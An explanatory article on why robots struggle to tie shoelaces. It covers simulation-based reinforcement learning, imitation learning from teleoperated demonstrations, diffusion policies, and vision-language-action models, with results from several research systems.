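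At the hand's average speed, the full sequence would take about seven minutes. The hand sometimes turned the wrong face, turned it back and carried on, and when a face stuck it often shifted its grip and tried again. The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand managed several rotations and flips in every case, though it had not practised under any of these conditions. The researchers didn't count successes in these tests, so the tests don't show how much each disturbance worsened the hand's performance.

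### The dispute over the result

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the announcement within days. According to Wiltz (2019), in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, he mainly complained that a conventional algorithm had chosen the moves, so the network had not really "solved" anything. He also criticised the low success rate, the sensors in the cube and the lack of evidence that the skill extended to other objects. He considered the work impressive "but mischaracterized", and proposed the title "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

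The complaint about the algorithm got the most attention but matters least for robotics. Computers have been able to solve the puzzle for decades, and knowing which face to turn doesn't make it easier to turn it with five fingers. OpenAI hadn't hidden the solver either, since both the paper and the announcement mention it, as Liang and Kurenkov point out in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*. Still, Marcus had a point about the title. The Next Web cites a Washington Post headline saying the hand had learned to solve the cube by itself, as a human would.

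The sensors are a more serious matter. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the robotics team, replied to Marcus that they also had results without sensors, which were weaker because of the vision system. Marcus wrote that the success rate without them was zero, and Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." Both could think they were right because, as the table above shows, the hand never completed the full scramble with cameras alone but completed half of it twice. The announcement lists the sensor-equipped cube among the team's prototypes, but doesn't mention that the 60 and 20 per cent success rates depended on it. A shoelace has no sensors to track its position, so the camera-only figures are the relevant ones for tying laces.

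The argument became rather bitter. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism", and Marcus replied that he was stating facts. The Next Web reported that Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but disliked the "weapons-grade press releases" used to spread it.

Roboticists were more concerned with Marcus's point about other objects. Marcin Andrychowicz of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that the cube was among the most complicated rigid objects and that others would not be much harder. He said he was confident the same method could train robots to handle deformable objects too. Dmitry Berenson disagreed. He saw the block and the cube as isolated tasks that had each taken "a huge amount of engineering", and he doubted that anyone could simulate all the mops, spills and floors a cleaning robot might come across.

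The project's history supports Berenson. By OpenAI's account, the team started in May 2017 and had solved the cube in simulation by July. Solving it with the real hand took another 27 months. When Akkaya and colleagues ran their 2018 block-turning policy again on the updated hand, it averaged 4 successful turns instead of the original 18.8, presumably because the hardware and the simulation had changed. Their best policy with automatic ranges averaged 32, so the new method was a real advance. But it worked for a hand and a cube that a large team had spent years modelling, and it gave little reason to expect that training the hand to handle another object would be quick.

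### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020, a year after the announcement. Outsiders found out in 2021, when Zaremba mentioned it in a podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?*. He said the company's methods worked extremely well where there was plenty of data, which robotics lacked. Language models first learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, which gives them general abilities before anyone trains them for a particular task. Zaremba thought this kind of pretraining gave models "IQ points" at a hundredth of the cost of his team's approach, but robotics had no comparable data to pretrain on.

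A lack of data can still explain why robots could not tie shoelaces, even after 13,000 years of simulated practice. All of that practice involved one hand and one puzzle, in a world that the team had to build piece by piece, so more of it would have added no data about shoelaces.

In VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, a company spokesperson gave the related reason that other work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, was producing faster progress. Zaremba did not think the robotics approach had failed. He said he would probably have continued with it if OpenAI had been a robotics company, but its aim was artificial general intelligence, and he thought some components needed for that were missing.

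### Why a lace is harder to simulate than a cube

Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a Rubik's Cube, as they do for any rigid object. Beyond these, a policy needs little more than the angles of the cube's six faces. A shoelace modeled as 50 points has about a hundred degrees of freedom, and the simulator has to calculate all of them at every step.

Simulators usually simplify a lace to a chain of short, rigid links with springs at the joints. More links give smoother curves but take longer to compute. Because a lace hardly stretches, the connections between links must be very stiff, and the simulator has to advance in tiny time steps to keep them stable. Any link can also touch any other, and a chain of 50 links has 1,176 pairs that are not neighbours. When a knot tightens, many of these pairs press together at once, each sticking or slipping.

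Small errors that hardly matter for a cube can cause failure with a shoelace. MuJoCo, the simulator OpenAI used, lets solid objects overlap slightly when pressed together. This does no harm in a puzzle with pieces 19 millimetres wide, and Akkaya and colleagues found that it resembled the natural give of a real cube. In a tight bow made of 2-millimetre lace, the same overlap could let one strand pass through another, and the policy would then be training on a different knot. OpenAI's vision network also had an average error of 6.5 millimetres on real images, which is tolerable for a cube but not for a lace.

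Randomisation helps when the simulator includes the relevant physical effects but uses inaccurate values for them. Training with a range of friction values, for example, can prepare a policy for cotton or nylon laces. But varying the friction cannot compensate for a simulator that leaves out how a lace twists.

*DeformX* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how much the simulator's accuracy matters. The researchers used PPO to train a robot arm to swing a rope so that its tip hit a target. They trained it once in a standard simulator that treats the rope as a chain of capsules, and once in their own, which models bending, twisting and contact more accurately. They tuned both simulators to match the movements of the same real rope and kept the training settings identical. The learned swings came close to the target in both simulators, but only those from the more accurate one transferred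 reliably to the real arm. The test was deliberately harsh, because a fast swing magnifies small errors and the arm could not correct itself mid-swing. Tying a knot is slower and gives the robot time to look, but it involves much more contact.

### Sim-to-real results in 2026

The 2019 training method is still in use. *Dex-One2Many* (2026), which teaches a robot hand from a single human demonstration, also uses PPO, random masses and frictions, and a second network with access to the simulator's exact state.

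Other researchers have improved on automatic domain randomisation. *DexSim2Real* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to help choose the randomisation, partly by rating how realistic the simulated images look. Its success rate at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere fell from 97 per cent in simulation to 92 per cent on the real robot, whereas the older method's fell from 94 to 78 per cent. For stacking on the real robot, the success rate was 86 per cent with DexSim2Real and 65 per cent with the older method. DexSim2Real averaged 78 per cent over six tasks, including tool use and turning an object in the hand.

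Training in simulation alone doesn't always work this well. *DEXTERA* (2026) reports that policies trained only on simulated data succeeded in 29 per cent of real trials on average. Adding data from the real robot raised this to 62 per cent. Inaccurate simulated physics was one remaining problem, and it caused the most trouble on tasks with several steps.

Cloth has proved easier for robots to handle than the 2019 debate might suggest. *SimWeaver* (2026) covers five tasks with deformable objects, one of them a plastic bag, and reports an average success rate of 91 per cent in the real world, with every task above 80. The policies learned from 200 simulated demonstrations per task, generated by a program without anyone operating a robot. The researchers based their simulator on physical measurements and imitated the way a real camera processes images. Their policy for grasping silk did as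 well as one trained on real data, and better when conditions changed, at about a hundredth of the cost. These results are strong evidence that training in simulation can work for at least some soft objects.

It is less clear how far such skills extend. *FabricBench* (2026) trained a general-purpose robot model on simulated demonstrations of six cloth tasks and ran 20 real trials of each. The tasks' order of difficulty was almost the same in reality as in simulation (the rank correlation was 0.94, equivalent to two neighbouring tasks swapping places). Without the simulated demonstrations, the model failed every real trial. In simulation, success at flattening cloth generally fell when the cloth started in a less familiar arrangement or looked different. *Instant-Fold* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that folded eight garments it had not practised with, after seeing three or four pictures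 of a person doing the folding. One cause of its failures was that its arms blocked the overhead camera's view, which would be a constant problem in tying a bow.

There has been some progress with rope as well. In *From Prediction to Action* (2026), a policy trained entirely in simulation controlled a real arm of a different make from the simulated one. The arm rearranged soft, medium and stiff cords on rough and smooth surfaces. But after each movement, the robot let go of the cord and moved its camera back until the whole cord was in view. A robot can't let go halfway through tying a bow, because the first loop would fall apart.

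Robots trained in simulation have only occasionally tied knots in reality, as one did with a necktie in 2024. *DexKnot* (2026), which deals with the more everyday job of knotting bags, notes that the gap between simulation and reality is especially large for highly deformable objects. The researchers trained their policy on human demonstrations instead.

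## Learning to tie shoelaces from human demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy people tying real laces, so it doesn't need a simulator. In 2024 it produced the first learned policy that could tie a bow, but people first had to record thousands of examples because none existed.

### What the web leaves out

The models that label photographs and write prose learned from material that people had already put online for other reasons. A photograph with a caption is nearly a training example already, and a page of text contains hundreds, since a model can learn to predict each word from the words before it. A training example for a robot has to pair its sensor readings at one moment with the movement that should come next. People don't record this kind of data, such as the angles of their finger joints, during everyday tasks like getting dressed.

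Videos of people tying shoes are plentiful, but they don't record forces, and the fingers hide much of the lace at the important moments. Cao, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *FACT* that even purpose-made datasets of people handling objects mostly lack force measurements. Even a perfect record of the hands would have to be adapted for a robot, because a gripper with two stiff jaws can't copy a movement that takes a thumb and two fingers.

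Written instructions are even less useful. When Google DeepMind announced its shoe-tying robot in *Our latest advances in robot dexterity* (2024), it remarked that a large language model could tell you how to tie your shoes but could not tie them, even if it were put inside a robot.

### Recording demonstrations by remote control

Teleoperation creates the missing record by having a person control the robot directly while a computer stores what the robot sensed and how it moved. In the ALOHA 2 system that Zhao and colleagues used, the operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy the angle of every joint. Each instant of the recording contains pictures from four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, and a command of 14 numbers (six joint angles for each arm and the opening of each gripper). At 50 commands a second, half a minute of tying gives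 1,500 examples. These don't have to be translated from human movements because they record the robot's own.

The demonstrations record force much less well. These arms had no force sensors, so the policy had to learn from images and joint positions. An arm pulling on a tight lace lags slightly behind its commanded position, which gives a crude measure of force. The operator may also have to judge the tension by eye. Li (2025), in a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, describes a teleoperation system that feeds contact forces back to the operator, arguing that imitation learning depends on good demonstrations.

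The main drawback of teleoperation is that every second of data takes a second of somebody's time and a second on a robot. The data also works only for robots of much the same design. Zhao and colleagues collected about 26,000 demonstrations of five tasks, using 35 operators and ten robots in two buildings over eight months, which is a little over a hundred demonstrations a day in total.

One way to collect more demonstrations is to record people without a robot. Cao and colleagues pretrained their FACT policy on about 2,000 hours of recordings from 1,000 people, who wore cameras and pressure-sensing gloves while they handled ordinary objects. They added 100 hours of robot recordings.

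### How small errors add up

Imitation has a well-known weakness even when the demonstrations are good. Suppose a policy makes T decisions during one attempt, and each wrong decision adds 1 to the loss. Let ε be its probability of making a wrong decision in a situation like those in the demonstrations. If mistakes had no effect on what came later, the expected loss would be εT.

With a lace, they do have an effect. If the gripper closes a few millimetres too far from the tip, the lace hangs at an angle that it never had in the recordings. The policy has no examples to go by, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong, which makes the situation stranger still. In the worst case, every decision after the first mistake is wrong too. A first mistake at decision t then costs T − t + 1, and it happens with a probability of at most ε. Adding up the possibilities gives

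expected loss ≤ εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

So the worst-case loss grows with the square of the number of decisions. Zhao and colleagues gave their policy 80 seconds to tie a shoe. At 50 movements a second, that is 4,000 decisions if the policy chooses each movement separately. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the policy makes an average of 0.4 wrong decisions per attempt (εT), but εT² is 1,600.

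This bound is only an upper limit, and the loss of a policy that can recover from mistakes may stay close to εT. Whether a policy can recover depends on whether the demonstrations include recoveries, which ε doesn't measure because it covers only familiar situations. The loss also counts departures from what the demonstrator would have done, rather than failures to tie the shoe. A policy can make a hundred harmless extra movements and still finish the bow, while wrapping the lace the wrong way once can ruin it.

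Under ALOHA Unleashed's *Lace Tying Protocol*, operators recording demonstrations could try again after dropping a lace, but if the laces tangled, they were supposed to abandon the attempt and reset the shoe by hand. The recordings therefore include people picking up dropped laces, but probably very few examples of people untangling laces. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues saw the trained policy retry after fumbles on every task, but it could not recover from tangled laces.

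Another approach is to bring the robot to a state covered by the demonstrations before it uses the learned policy. *Exploration-assisted Bottleneck Transition Toward Robust and Data-efficient Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) applies this to tying an overhand knot. All 157 demonstrations start with the robot holding both ends of the rope. When the rope starts in another state, the robot makes up to 20 exploratory movements to reach that starting point before using the policy.

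### Predicting a second of movement at once

A policy can also make fewer decisions. Zhao and colleagues' policy predicts an action chunk, a sequence of 50 movements that lasts one second. The robot carries out the whole chunk and looks again, and the policy predicts the next one. An 80-second attempt then takes 80 decisions instead of 4,000, which reduces T² by a factor of 2,500.

That overstates the benefit, because a wrong chunk wastes up to 50 movements instead of one, and 50 movements are harder to get right than one. If a chunk were 50 times as likely to be wrong as a single movement, these two factors of 50 would cancel the gain, and the worst case would be as bad as before. Chunks help only to the extent that their error rate rises more slowly than their length. There is good reason to expect this, because the movements within one second are closely related. Once the policy has correctly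 judged which way to carry the lace, most of the chunk follows from that judgement.

The drawback is that the robot doesn't react to anything it sees during a chunk. If the lace slips just after a chunk starts, the gripper keeps moving for almost a second as if it still held the lace. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that planning once a second may be too slow for tasks that need quick reactions. In a simulated peg insertion task, a single training run with chunks of 10 reached a 66 per cent success rate, while three runs with chunks of 50 averaged 58 per cent. They kept chunks of 50 for the real robot because that length seemed to work well on all the tasks, and say that the best length varies a lot between tasks.

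### Why averaging fails, and how a diffusion policy avoids it

People tie laces in different ways. Suppose half the operators carry the lace past the left side of a loop and half past the right, each 3 centimetres from the centre, at positions −3 and +3. A network that must give one answer and is trained to minimise squared error will learn to predict 0, where the average squared error is 9, compared with 18 at either position the operators used. But 0 is the middle of the loop, where none of them carried the lace. Absolute error is hardly better, because its average is 3 centimetres at every position from −3 to +3, so minimising it doesn't rule out the middle.

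A diffusion policy can learn both routes and pick one. Zhao and colleagues' version treats a chunk as a list of 700 numbers (50 movements of 14 numbers each) and learns to recover it from noise. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a recorded chunk, a, and the observation, o, which consists of the camera images and joint positions at the moment the chunk began.
2. Pick a noise level, k, between 1 and 50, and draw 700 random numbers, z, from a bell curve.
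3. Mix the two: x = √αₖ·a + √(1 − αₖ)·z. The fixed number αₖ is close to 1 for low noise levels, where x is almost the original chunk, and close to 0 for high ones, where x is almost pure noise.
4. Give the network x, k and o, and have it estimate the noise. Call the estimate ẑ.
5. Adjust the network's weights, θ, to bring the estimate closer to the real noise.

The training loss is the average squared difference between the two:

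L(θ) = E[ ‖z − ẑ(x, k, o; θ)‖² ]

The average, E, is over recorded chunks, noise levels and random draws.

To choose a movement, the robot's computer starts with 700 random numbers at the highest noise level. The network estimates the noise, and removing it gives a rough guess at the chunk, â = (x − √(1 − αₖ)·ẑ)/√αₖ. The program then mixes this guess with slightly less noise than before, using the formula in step 3 with the next value of α, and repeats. After 50 rounds the noise is gone and the robot carries out the chunk. The rounds take 0.043 seconds in total on a high-end desktop graphics card.

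In the first few rounds, the guess lies somewhere between the two routes around the loop. But the random starting numbers lean slightly to one side. As the noise falls, x looks more and more like a noisy version of, say, the left-hand route, and each new guess moves further in that direction. Another random start would lead to the right-hand route. Chunks also help, because by the end of a second the gripper has usually moved far enough to one side to make the next decision clear.

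Zhao and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a similar network to minimise absolute error. When hanging up a crumpled shirt, it succeeded in 25 per cent of trials, compared with 70 per cent for the diffusion policy. They didn't run the comparison on laces, where the benefit may have been smaller because the demonstrators all learned the same technique from the protocol. In simulation, the diffusion policy did better on two tasks but did worse on a third, which had only 201 demonstrations, by 48 per cent to 58. The researchers found that the simpler method often did better when data was scarce.

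Some newer policies use a closely related method called flow matching. In Cao and colleagues' version, the mixture is x = (1 − τ)·a + τ·z, where τ runs from 0 (the clean chunk) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict z − a, the direction from the chunk to the noise. Their policy follows that direction backwards in ten steps instead of 50.

### ALOHA Unleashed

Zhao and colleagues' robot had two arms, each with a simple two-jaw gripper. Human operators recorded 5,133 lace demonstrations, 2,212 starting with the shoe centred and the laces spread outwards and 2,921 with a messier start. If these typically took about 29 seconds, like the shirt demonstrations, they total roughly 40 hours. The operators trained mostly with written instructions and a few test recordings that researchers reviewed, but for laces the researchers also gave a short lesson in person.

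The policy was a network with 217 million weights, and training it took 265 hours on 64 of Google's AI chips. Web data played a small part, because the layers that process the camera images started from a network already trained to label the photographs in ImageNet.

The robot tied only the second half of the bow. The protocol calls the task "the second stage" of tying laces, and the operator first ties "a simple loop" by hand on each shoe and lays the laces out to the side. Zhao and colleagues tested the robot from the same range of starting positions they used in data collection, so the first half-knot must have been in place in the tests too. The robot never had to cross the laces, tuck one end under the other or pull the half-knot snug.

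The technique also seems to have been chosen to suit grippers. Both arms loop the laces at the same time, from opposite ends. Both grippers then open, grasp the laces again in the right orientation and pull outwards together. The robot can let go in the middle of a bow if the laces stay in place until it grasps them again. With this technique, neither gripper has to hold a finished loop still while the other winds a lace around it.

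The policy tied 14 bows in 20 trials (70 per cent) with the laces laid out and 8 in 20 (40 per cent) with the messier start. With so few trials, the true rates are quite uncertain, but the policy was clearly doing more than replaying a recording. When the shoe was turned, the policy first straightened it and then switched to tying, without a separate program to trigger the change. It also coped with differences between robots. When the researchers later measured a dozen of them, the positions of the arms' bases varied by up to 11 millimetres, more than five times the thickness of the laces in the pendulum experiment. They suspect that the policy learned to guide the gripper by where it appears relative to the object, not by exact positions.

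A trial counted as a success if the robot completed all the steps, so a success doesn't show that the bow would stay tied while someone walked. Gizmodo complained that the loops in the 2024 video were so big that anyone wearing the shoe would trip over them.

The tests also don't show how well the policy would work on an unfamiliar shoe. The protocol lists two models of shoe as examples. Zhao and colleagues saw some transfer with shirts but report no similar test for laces. A policy trained on short-sleeved children's shirts sometimes hung up a grey, long-sleeved adult one, and it also had successes on a robot in a different building.

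Results with rope give some reason for caution. *RoboHitch* (2026) describes a one-armed system that ties a hitch, a simpler knot than a bow. With the nylon rope it was trained on, it succeeded in 42 of 50 trials. In smaller tests of five trials each, it succeeded four times against an unfamiliar background, three times with a thicker rope, and never with a polypropylene rope, which was much stiffer and sprang back when bent. Most shoelaces are limp, so they may differ from one another less than these ropes did, but a policy trained on one or two kinds has little chance to learn how the others behave.

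### How many demonstrations a task needs

Zhao and colleagues used shirts to measure the effect of less data. They trained a somewhat smaller network on random subsets of the demonstrations and tested each version on shirts that started out either flat and centred or rotated and crumpled.

| Share of the data | Demonstrations | Success, flat shirt | Success, crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,658 | 75% | 70% |
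| Three quarters | 6,493 | 75% | 70% |
| Half | 4,329 | 85% | 20% |
| One quarter | 2,164 | 30% | 0% |

Half the data was enough for the flat shirt. The apparent improvement to 85 per cent is only two trials in 20, so it is probably chance. The crumpled shirt needed far more data because a shirt can be crumpled in many more ways than it can be flat, and the policy needs examples of enough of them to learn how to smooth it out. The last quarter of the data made no measurable difference on either task.

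The shirt results can't establish whether more demonstrations would have improved the lace policy, so the same table for laces would be useful. With 5,133 demonstrations, the policy may still have been improving quickly, in which case another thousand or two would have raised the 40 per cent considerably. Or it may already have levelled off because of some other limit, perhaps the grippers or the cameras' view.

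The quality of the demonstrations mattered as well. Training on the one-quarter subset had given 30 per cent success on flat shirts. The researchers then kept only the shorter recordings from that subset, because operators who finished quickly had usually made fewer mistakes. Keeping the faster half raised success to 55 per cent with only 1,082 demonstrations. Keeping just the fastest quarter, 541 nearly flawless recordings, gave 40 per cent. The researchers suggest that the training data must include some mistakes for a policy to learn to recover from them. This fits the theory of compounding errors, although with 20 trials per version the difference between 55 and 40 per cent is weak evidence.

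### Bow-tying results in 2026

In late 2026, two systems tied shoelaces using far less task-specific data. They came from overlapping teams with several members at Stanford University. One, FACT, was published in October. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) described the other in *STRING*, published in November. Both systems used two arms with five-fingered hands.

| System | Examples of lace tying | Trials | Success |
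|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA Unleashed, laces laid out | 5,133 teleoperated | 20 | 70% |
| ALOHA Unleashed, messy start | the same 5,133 | 20 | 40% |
| FACT | 10 teleoperated, 90 by hand with a sensing glove | 10 | 20% |
| STRING | 1 by hand | 20 | 25% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the robots, shoes and starting positions differed. FACT's task also seems to have been longer, since it included crossing the laces and pulling them tight. The 2024 system has the highest success rate in the table, but it used about fifty times as many demonstrations as FACT.

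FACT was pretrained on the 2,100 hours of people and robots handling other things before it was trained on the 100 lace examples. This pretraining appears to have been essential. A version pretrained on the robot recordings alone tied no shoes, nor did Cao and colleagues' two comparison models, π0.5 and T-Rex, after further training on the same 100 examples. The effect of the 90 demonstrations by hand is harder to judge, because the success rate was 10 per cent without them and 20 per cent with them, a difference of only one shoe.

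STRING instead uses an agent built on a large language model to write the programs that control the robot. It has no policy network and no teleoperated data. Three cameras film a person doing the task once, and the agent reconstructs the hands and the object from the footage. It then rehearses the task in a custom simulator that calculates contact so that strands don't pass through each other. The agent uses these rehearsals to work out a series of subgoals and a trajectory to reach each one. For a rope, the subgoals are to cross it, thread it and tighten it.

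On the real robot, the agent carries out one subgoal at a time. Before each one, it builds a 3D model of the scene from the cameras and shifts the planned movement to fit. In one run with a rope, it shifted the plan by 5.8 centimetres, and corrections to the hand's position reduced its error from 5.9 centimetres to 0.5 before it touched the rope. Afterwards the agent checks the result, and if the check fails, it undoes that stage and repeats it with a small change. In another run, the hand was supposed to pick up both strands, but the cameras showed 94 per cent of the rope still on the table, so the agent tried again a centimetre lower and got all of it. This directly addresses compounding errors, because a mistake rarely affects more than one stage.

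It is also very slow, taking an average of 15.8 minutes to tie a shoe, about twelve times the limit in the ALOHA Unleashed trials. Knotting a rope took 13.6 minutes and succeeded 65 per cent of the time. Even so, Google DeepMind's remark about language models no longer fully holds, because one has now tied a real shoe using a robot, although it needed a lot of help. Cao and colleagues gave three leading models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, the same film, robot and simulator, but not STRING's procedure for rehearsing and checking. Each failed all 20 attempts at the shoelace.

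STRING failed with the lace mostly during the final pull, which requires applying a small, precise force to a thin cord. The agent could read that force in the simulator but had only cameras on the real robot.

Tying shoelaces is sometimes confused with threading them through the eyelets. Despite its title, *China develops world's first robot that can tie shoelaces* (Zhao, 2025), a news item from the broadcaster CGTN, describes a robot that threads laces.

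## Pretrained robot models and practice on the real robot

Zhao and colleagues trained their lace policy on thousands of demonstrations of a single task, and a different task would have needed thousands more. Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are designed to carry over what a robot learns from one task to the next. Engineers start with a network trained on images and text from the web, train it on recordings of many tasks, often from several kinds of robot, and then train it on the task they want. If this works, a robot that has already handled socks, cups and bags should need far fewer examples of laces.

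### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone tells a robot to turn a sock inside out. A typical VLA goes through these steps:

1. It cuts each camera image into small squares and converts every square into a list of numbers, called a token. The words of the instruction become tokens too, and so, in many models, do the positions of the robot's joints.
2. The tokens pass through a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others.
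3. Another part of the network uses the result to produce an action chunk, often by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them into movements.
4. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again.

The second step is what connects the words to the picture. From every token, a layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v). The share of its information that token i takes from token j is

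aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), with sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d

where d is the length of the query and key lists, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The score s is high when i's query matches j's key. Token i then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share. With only two tokens to draw on and scores of 2 and 0, the shares would be 0.88 and 0.12. Training determines how the layer computes queries and keys, so nobody has to write a rule that the opening of the sock matters for this instruction.

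Some models skip the flow matching in the third step and write movements as tokens, one after another, as a chatbot writes words. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that released its first VLA, π0, in October 2024, has used both methods. In January 2025 it introduced a way of converting movements into tokens that made training five times faster. But producing tokens one at a time can delay the robot's next movement.

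*CLIFT* (2026) adapts a Google DeepMind model to a humanoid robot. The policy receives a regular and a wide-angle picture from the robot's head, the joint positions of its upper body, and the tilt, heading and height of its trunk. It outputs 1.6 seconds of target angles for the arms and hands, plus a walking speed and direction. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, converts these into commands for all the joints and keeps the robot balanced. Helix 02, which the robot maker Figure released in early 2026, has a third layer on top for reasoning about long tasks. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a robotics newsletter, reports that Helix 02 completed a four-minute job of 61 actions.

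The 1.6-second chunks have the same drawback as the one-second chunks in the 2024 shoe-tying work, because the policy makes a new plan only after finishing the old one. In June 2025 Physical Intelligence described a way to avoid this by having the model plan the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. In March 2026 it added short-term and long-term memory for tasks lasting more than ten minutes. Memory could also help with laces, because earlier pictures would make it easier for the policy to locate a strand that has just disappeared under another.

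### What each stage of training adds

In the first stage, which involves no robots, the network processes images and text and learns to predict the text. Its loss for each word is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct word, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. By the end of this stage, the network can name a sock and describe how to turn one inside out, but it has no output that could move an arm.

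In the second stage, robot pretraining, engineers add the part that produces movements and train the model on demonstrations of many different tasks. A model that uses flow matching learns the same way as the FACT lace policy. Robot pretraining can also change the weights from the first stage, overwriting some of what the network learned from the web. In May 2025, Physical Intelligence published a training method meant to preserve that knowledge.

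The third stage, fine-tuning, uses the same loss, but the demonstrations come from one task on one robot. Because the model can already reach, grasp and pull, most of its weights need only small changes. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a trial fine-tuning service. Customers upload recordings from their own robots, the company fine-tunes its latest model on them, and the resulting policy runs on the company's computers and controls the robot over the internet.

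Some developers add a fourth stage, in which the robot practises the task and learns from the results.

### Holson's household challenges

A developer can make a VLA look good by choosing which tasks it attempts, so an outsider's list is a better test. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges, divided into five events with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each, and demonstrated them himself. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he said he had picked tasks he thought would need more than cameras and simple grippers. He expected the first bronze medals within a month or two, and thought the hardest tasks might take a year or a year and a half.

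The first big set of results came after three months, in Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, published on 22 December 2025. The company fine-tuned its latest model, based on π0.6, on each task separately. Most of the work was collecting demonstrations, and most tasks needed less than nine hours of them.

| Event | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle: done | Not reported | Not reported |
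| Laundry | Turn a dress shirt right side out and hang it up: impossible for this robot | Turn a sock inside out: done | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done |
| Tools | Use a key: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Clean a window with a spray bottle and paper towels: done |
| Fingertips | Peel an orange: done only with a tool | Use a dog poop bag: done | Not reported |
| Wet jobs | Wash a greasy pan: done | Clean peanut butter off the fingers: done | Wipe a countertop: done |

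The robot's hardware kept it from winning the remaining two gold medals. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a metal tool, which the rules forbid. Scientific American credits the company with 11 of the 15 challenges, but that total seems to include the orange, which the company did not count.

The policies often did these tasks inconsistently. On average they completed the task in 52 per cent of attempts and got 72 per cent of the way through it. If a completed attempt counts as 100 per cent progress, the failed ones got an average of (72 − 52)/48, or about 42 per cent of the way, so a typical failure came well before the end. Physical Intelligence pointed out that it had not tried everything that might raise these rates, such as practice by reinforcement learning.

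Still, the speed of the results surprised Holson, who called it "wild". He had doubted that language models would do much for robots, because the models were best at planning, and listing the steps for making tea is easier than picking up the teapot. He now thinks it helps a great deal if a model has learned what a teapot is before anyone trains it to move one. But he also told Scientific American that the same policy might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. He estimated that each step towards handling such changes takes about ten times as much data, which turns days of recording into weeks or months.

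Nobody in the first round peeled the orange by hand, but in April 2026 a Chinese company, Xingdong Era, reported that its robot had done so. According to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), the robot peeled the orange 35 per cent faster than Physical Intelligence's had with the tool. It used the key 25 per cent faster, and turned the sock 30 per cent faster after training on 32 per cent fewer examples. These are the company's own comparisons of speed, and they don't show whether its robot was also more dependable. Holson has since released a harder set of challenges.

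### What the comparison without robot pretraining isolates

Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model, which had been through the first stage of training but not the second. It completed none of the tasks and averaged 9 per cent progress on them.

This is probably the most informative result in the post. Both models had learned from the web, and presumably both trained on the same demonstrations of each task. The main difference was the robot pretraining, so the gap between 9 and 72 per cent measures how much that stage contributed when task data was scarce. Without it, web training and eight hours of demonstrations were far from enough to teach a model to turn socks inside out.

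The comparison doesn't show how much the web stage contributed, because both models had it. Testing that would take a third model, pretrained on robot data alone. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the amount of robot data from the effect of its variety, and a company deciding what to record next would want to know which matters more.

The 2024 shoe-tying policy had no robot pretraining and still tied most of its bows when the laces were laid out neatly, so robot pretraining is not always necessary. But that policy learned from thousands of demonstrations. Although socks and laces may not be equally hard, the sock and shoelace results together suggest that robot pretraining can replace a lot of task data.

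But π0.5, an earlier model from the same company, tied no shoes after the FACT researchers fine-tuned it on 100 examples. Those examples probably amount to much less than nine hours of data, so a newer model fine-tuned on a full day of lace demonstrations might do better.

Physical Intelligence concludes more broadly that Moravec's paradox is really a problem of missing data. The company sells models trained on robot data, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but its own comparison supports it.

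### Learning from recordings of people

Teleoperation is slow, so developers would like to use videos of people instead, even though videos leave out a lot. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robot models become able to learn tasks from human video as the models grow. One plausible reason is that a model trained on many robot bodies has already learned to ignore the differences between them, and can treat a human hand as another body.

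In the lace experiments of late 2026, FACT tied shoes only when its pretraining included recordings of people, but those people wore pressure-sensing gloves, so the recordings contained much more information than ordinary video. STRING needed only one filmed demonstration, but it also needed three cameras and a long rehearsal in simulation. Neither result shows that a robot could learn to tie a bow from the shoe-tying videos already on the web.

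### How practice improves a copied skill

Like any policy learned by imitation, a fine-tuned policy is trained on few examples of the situations its own mistakes lead to. When the robot practises, it gets into those situations, and the recordings show which movements got it out of them.

A robot that starts with random movements would almost never thread or tie a lace, so it would have no reward to learn from. A policy that already succeeds half the time gets useful feedback within the first few attempts. This is why practice on a real robot can work with hundreds of attempts, whereas OpenAI's hand needed 13,000 years of simulated practice.

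*π∗0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) describes Physical Intelligence's method, called RECAP. It works in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person records whether each attempt succeeded, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate from the camera images how well the attempt is going. Each time step earns a reward of −1 until the task is complete, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. For an attempt that is going to succeed, the value V is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left.
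3. For each movement in the recordings, the program calculates the advantage, A, which measures how much better things went than the value function expected.
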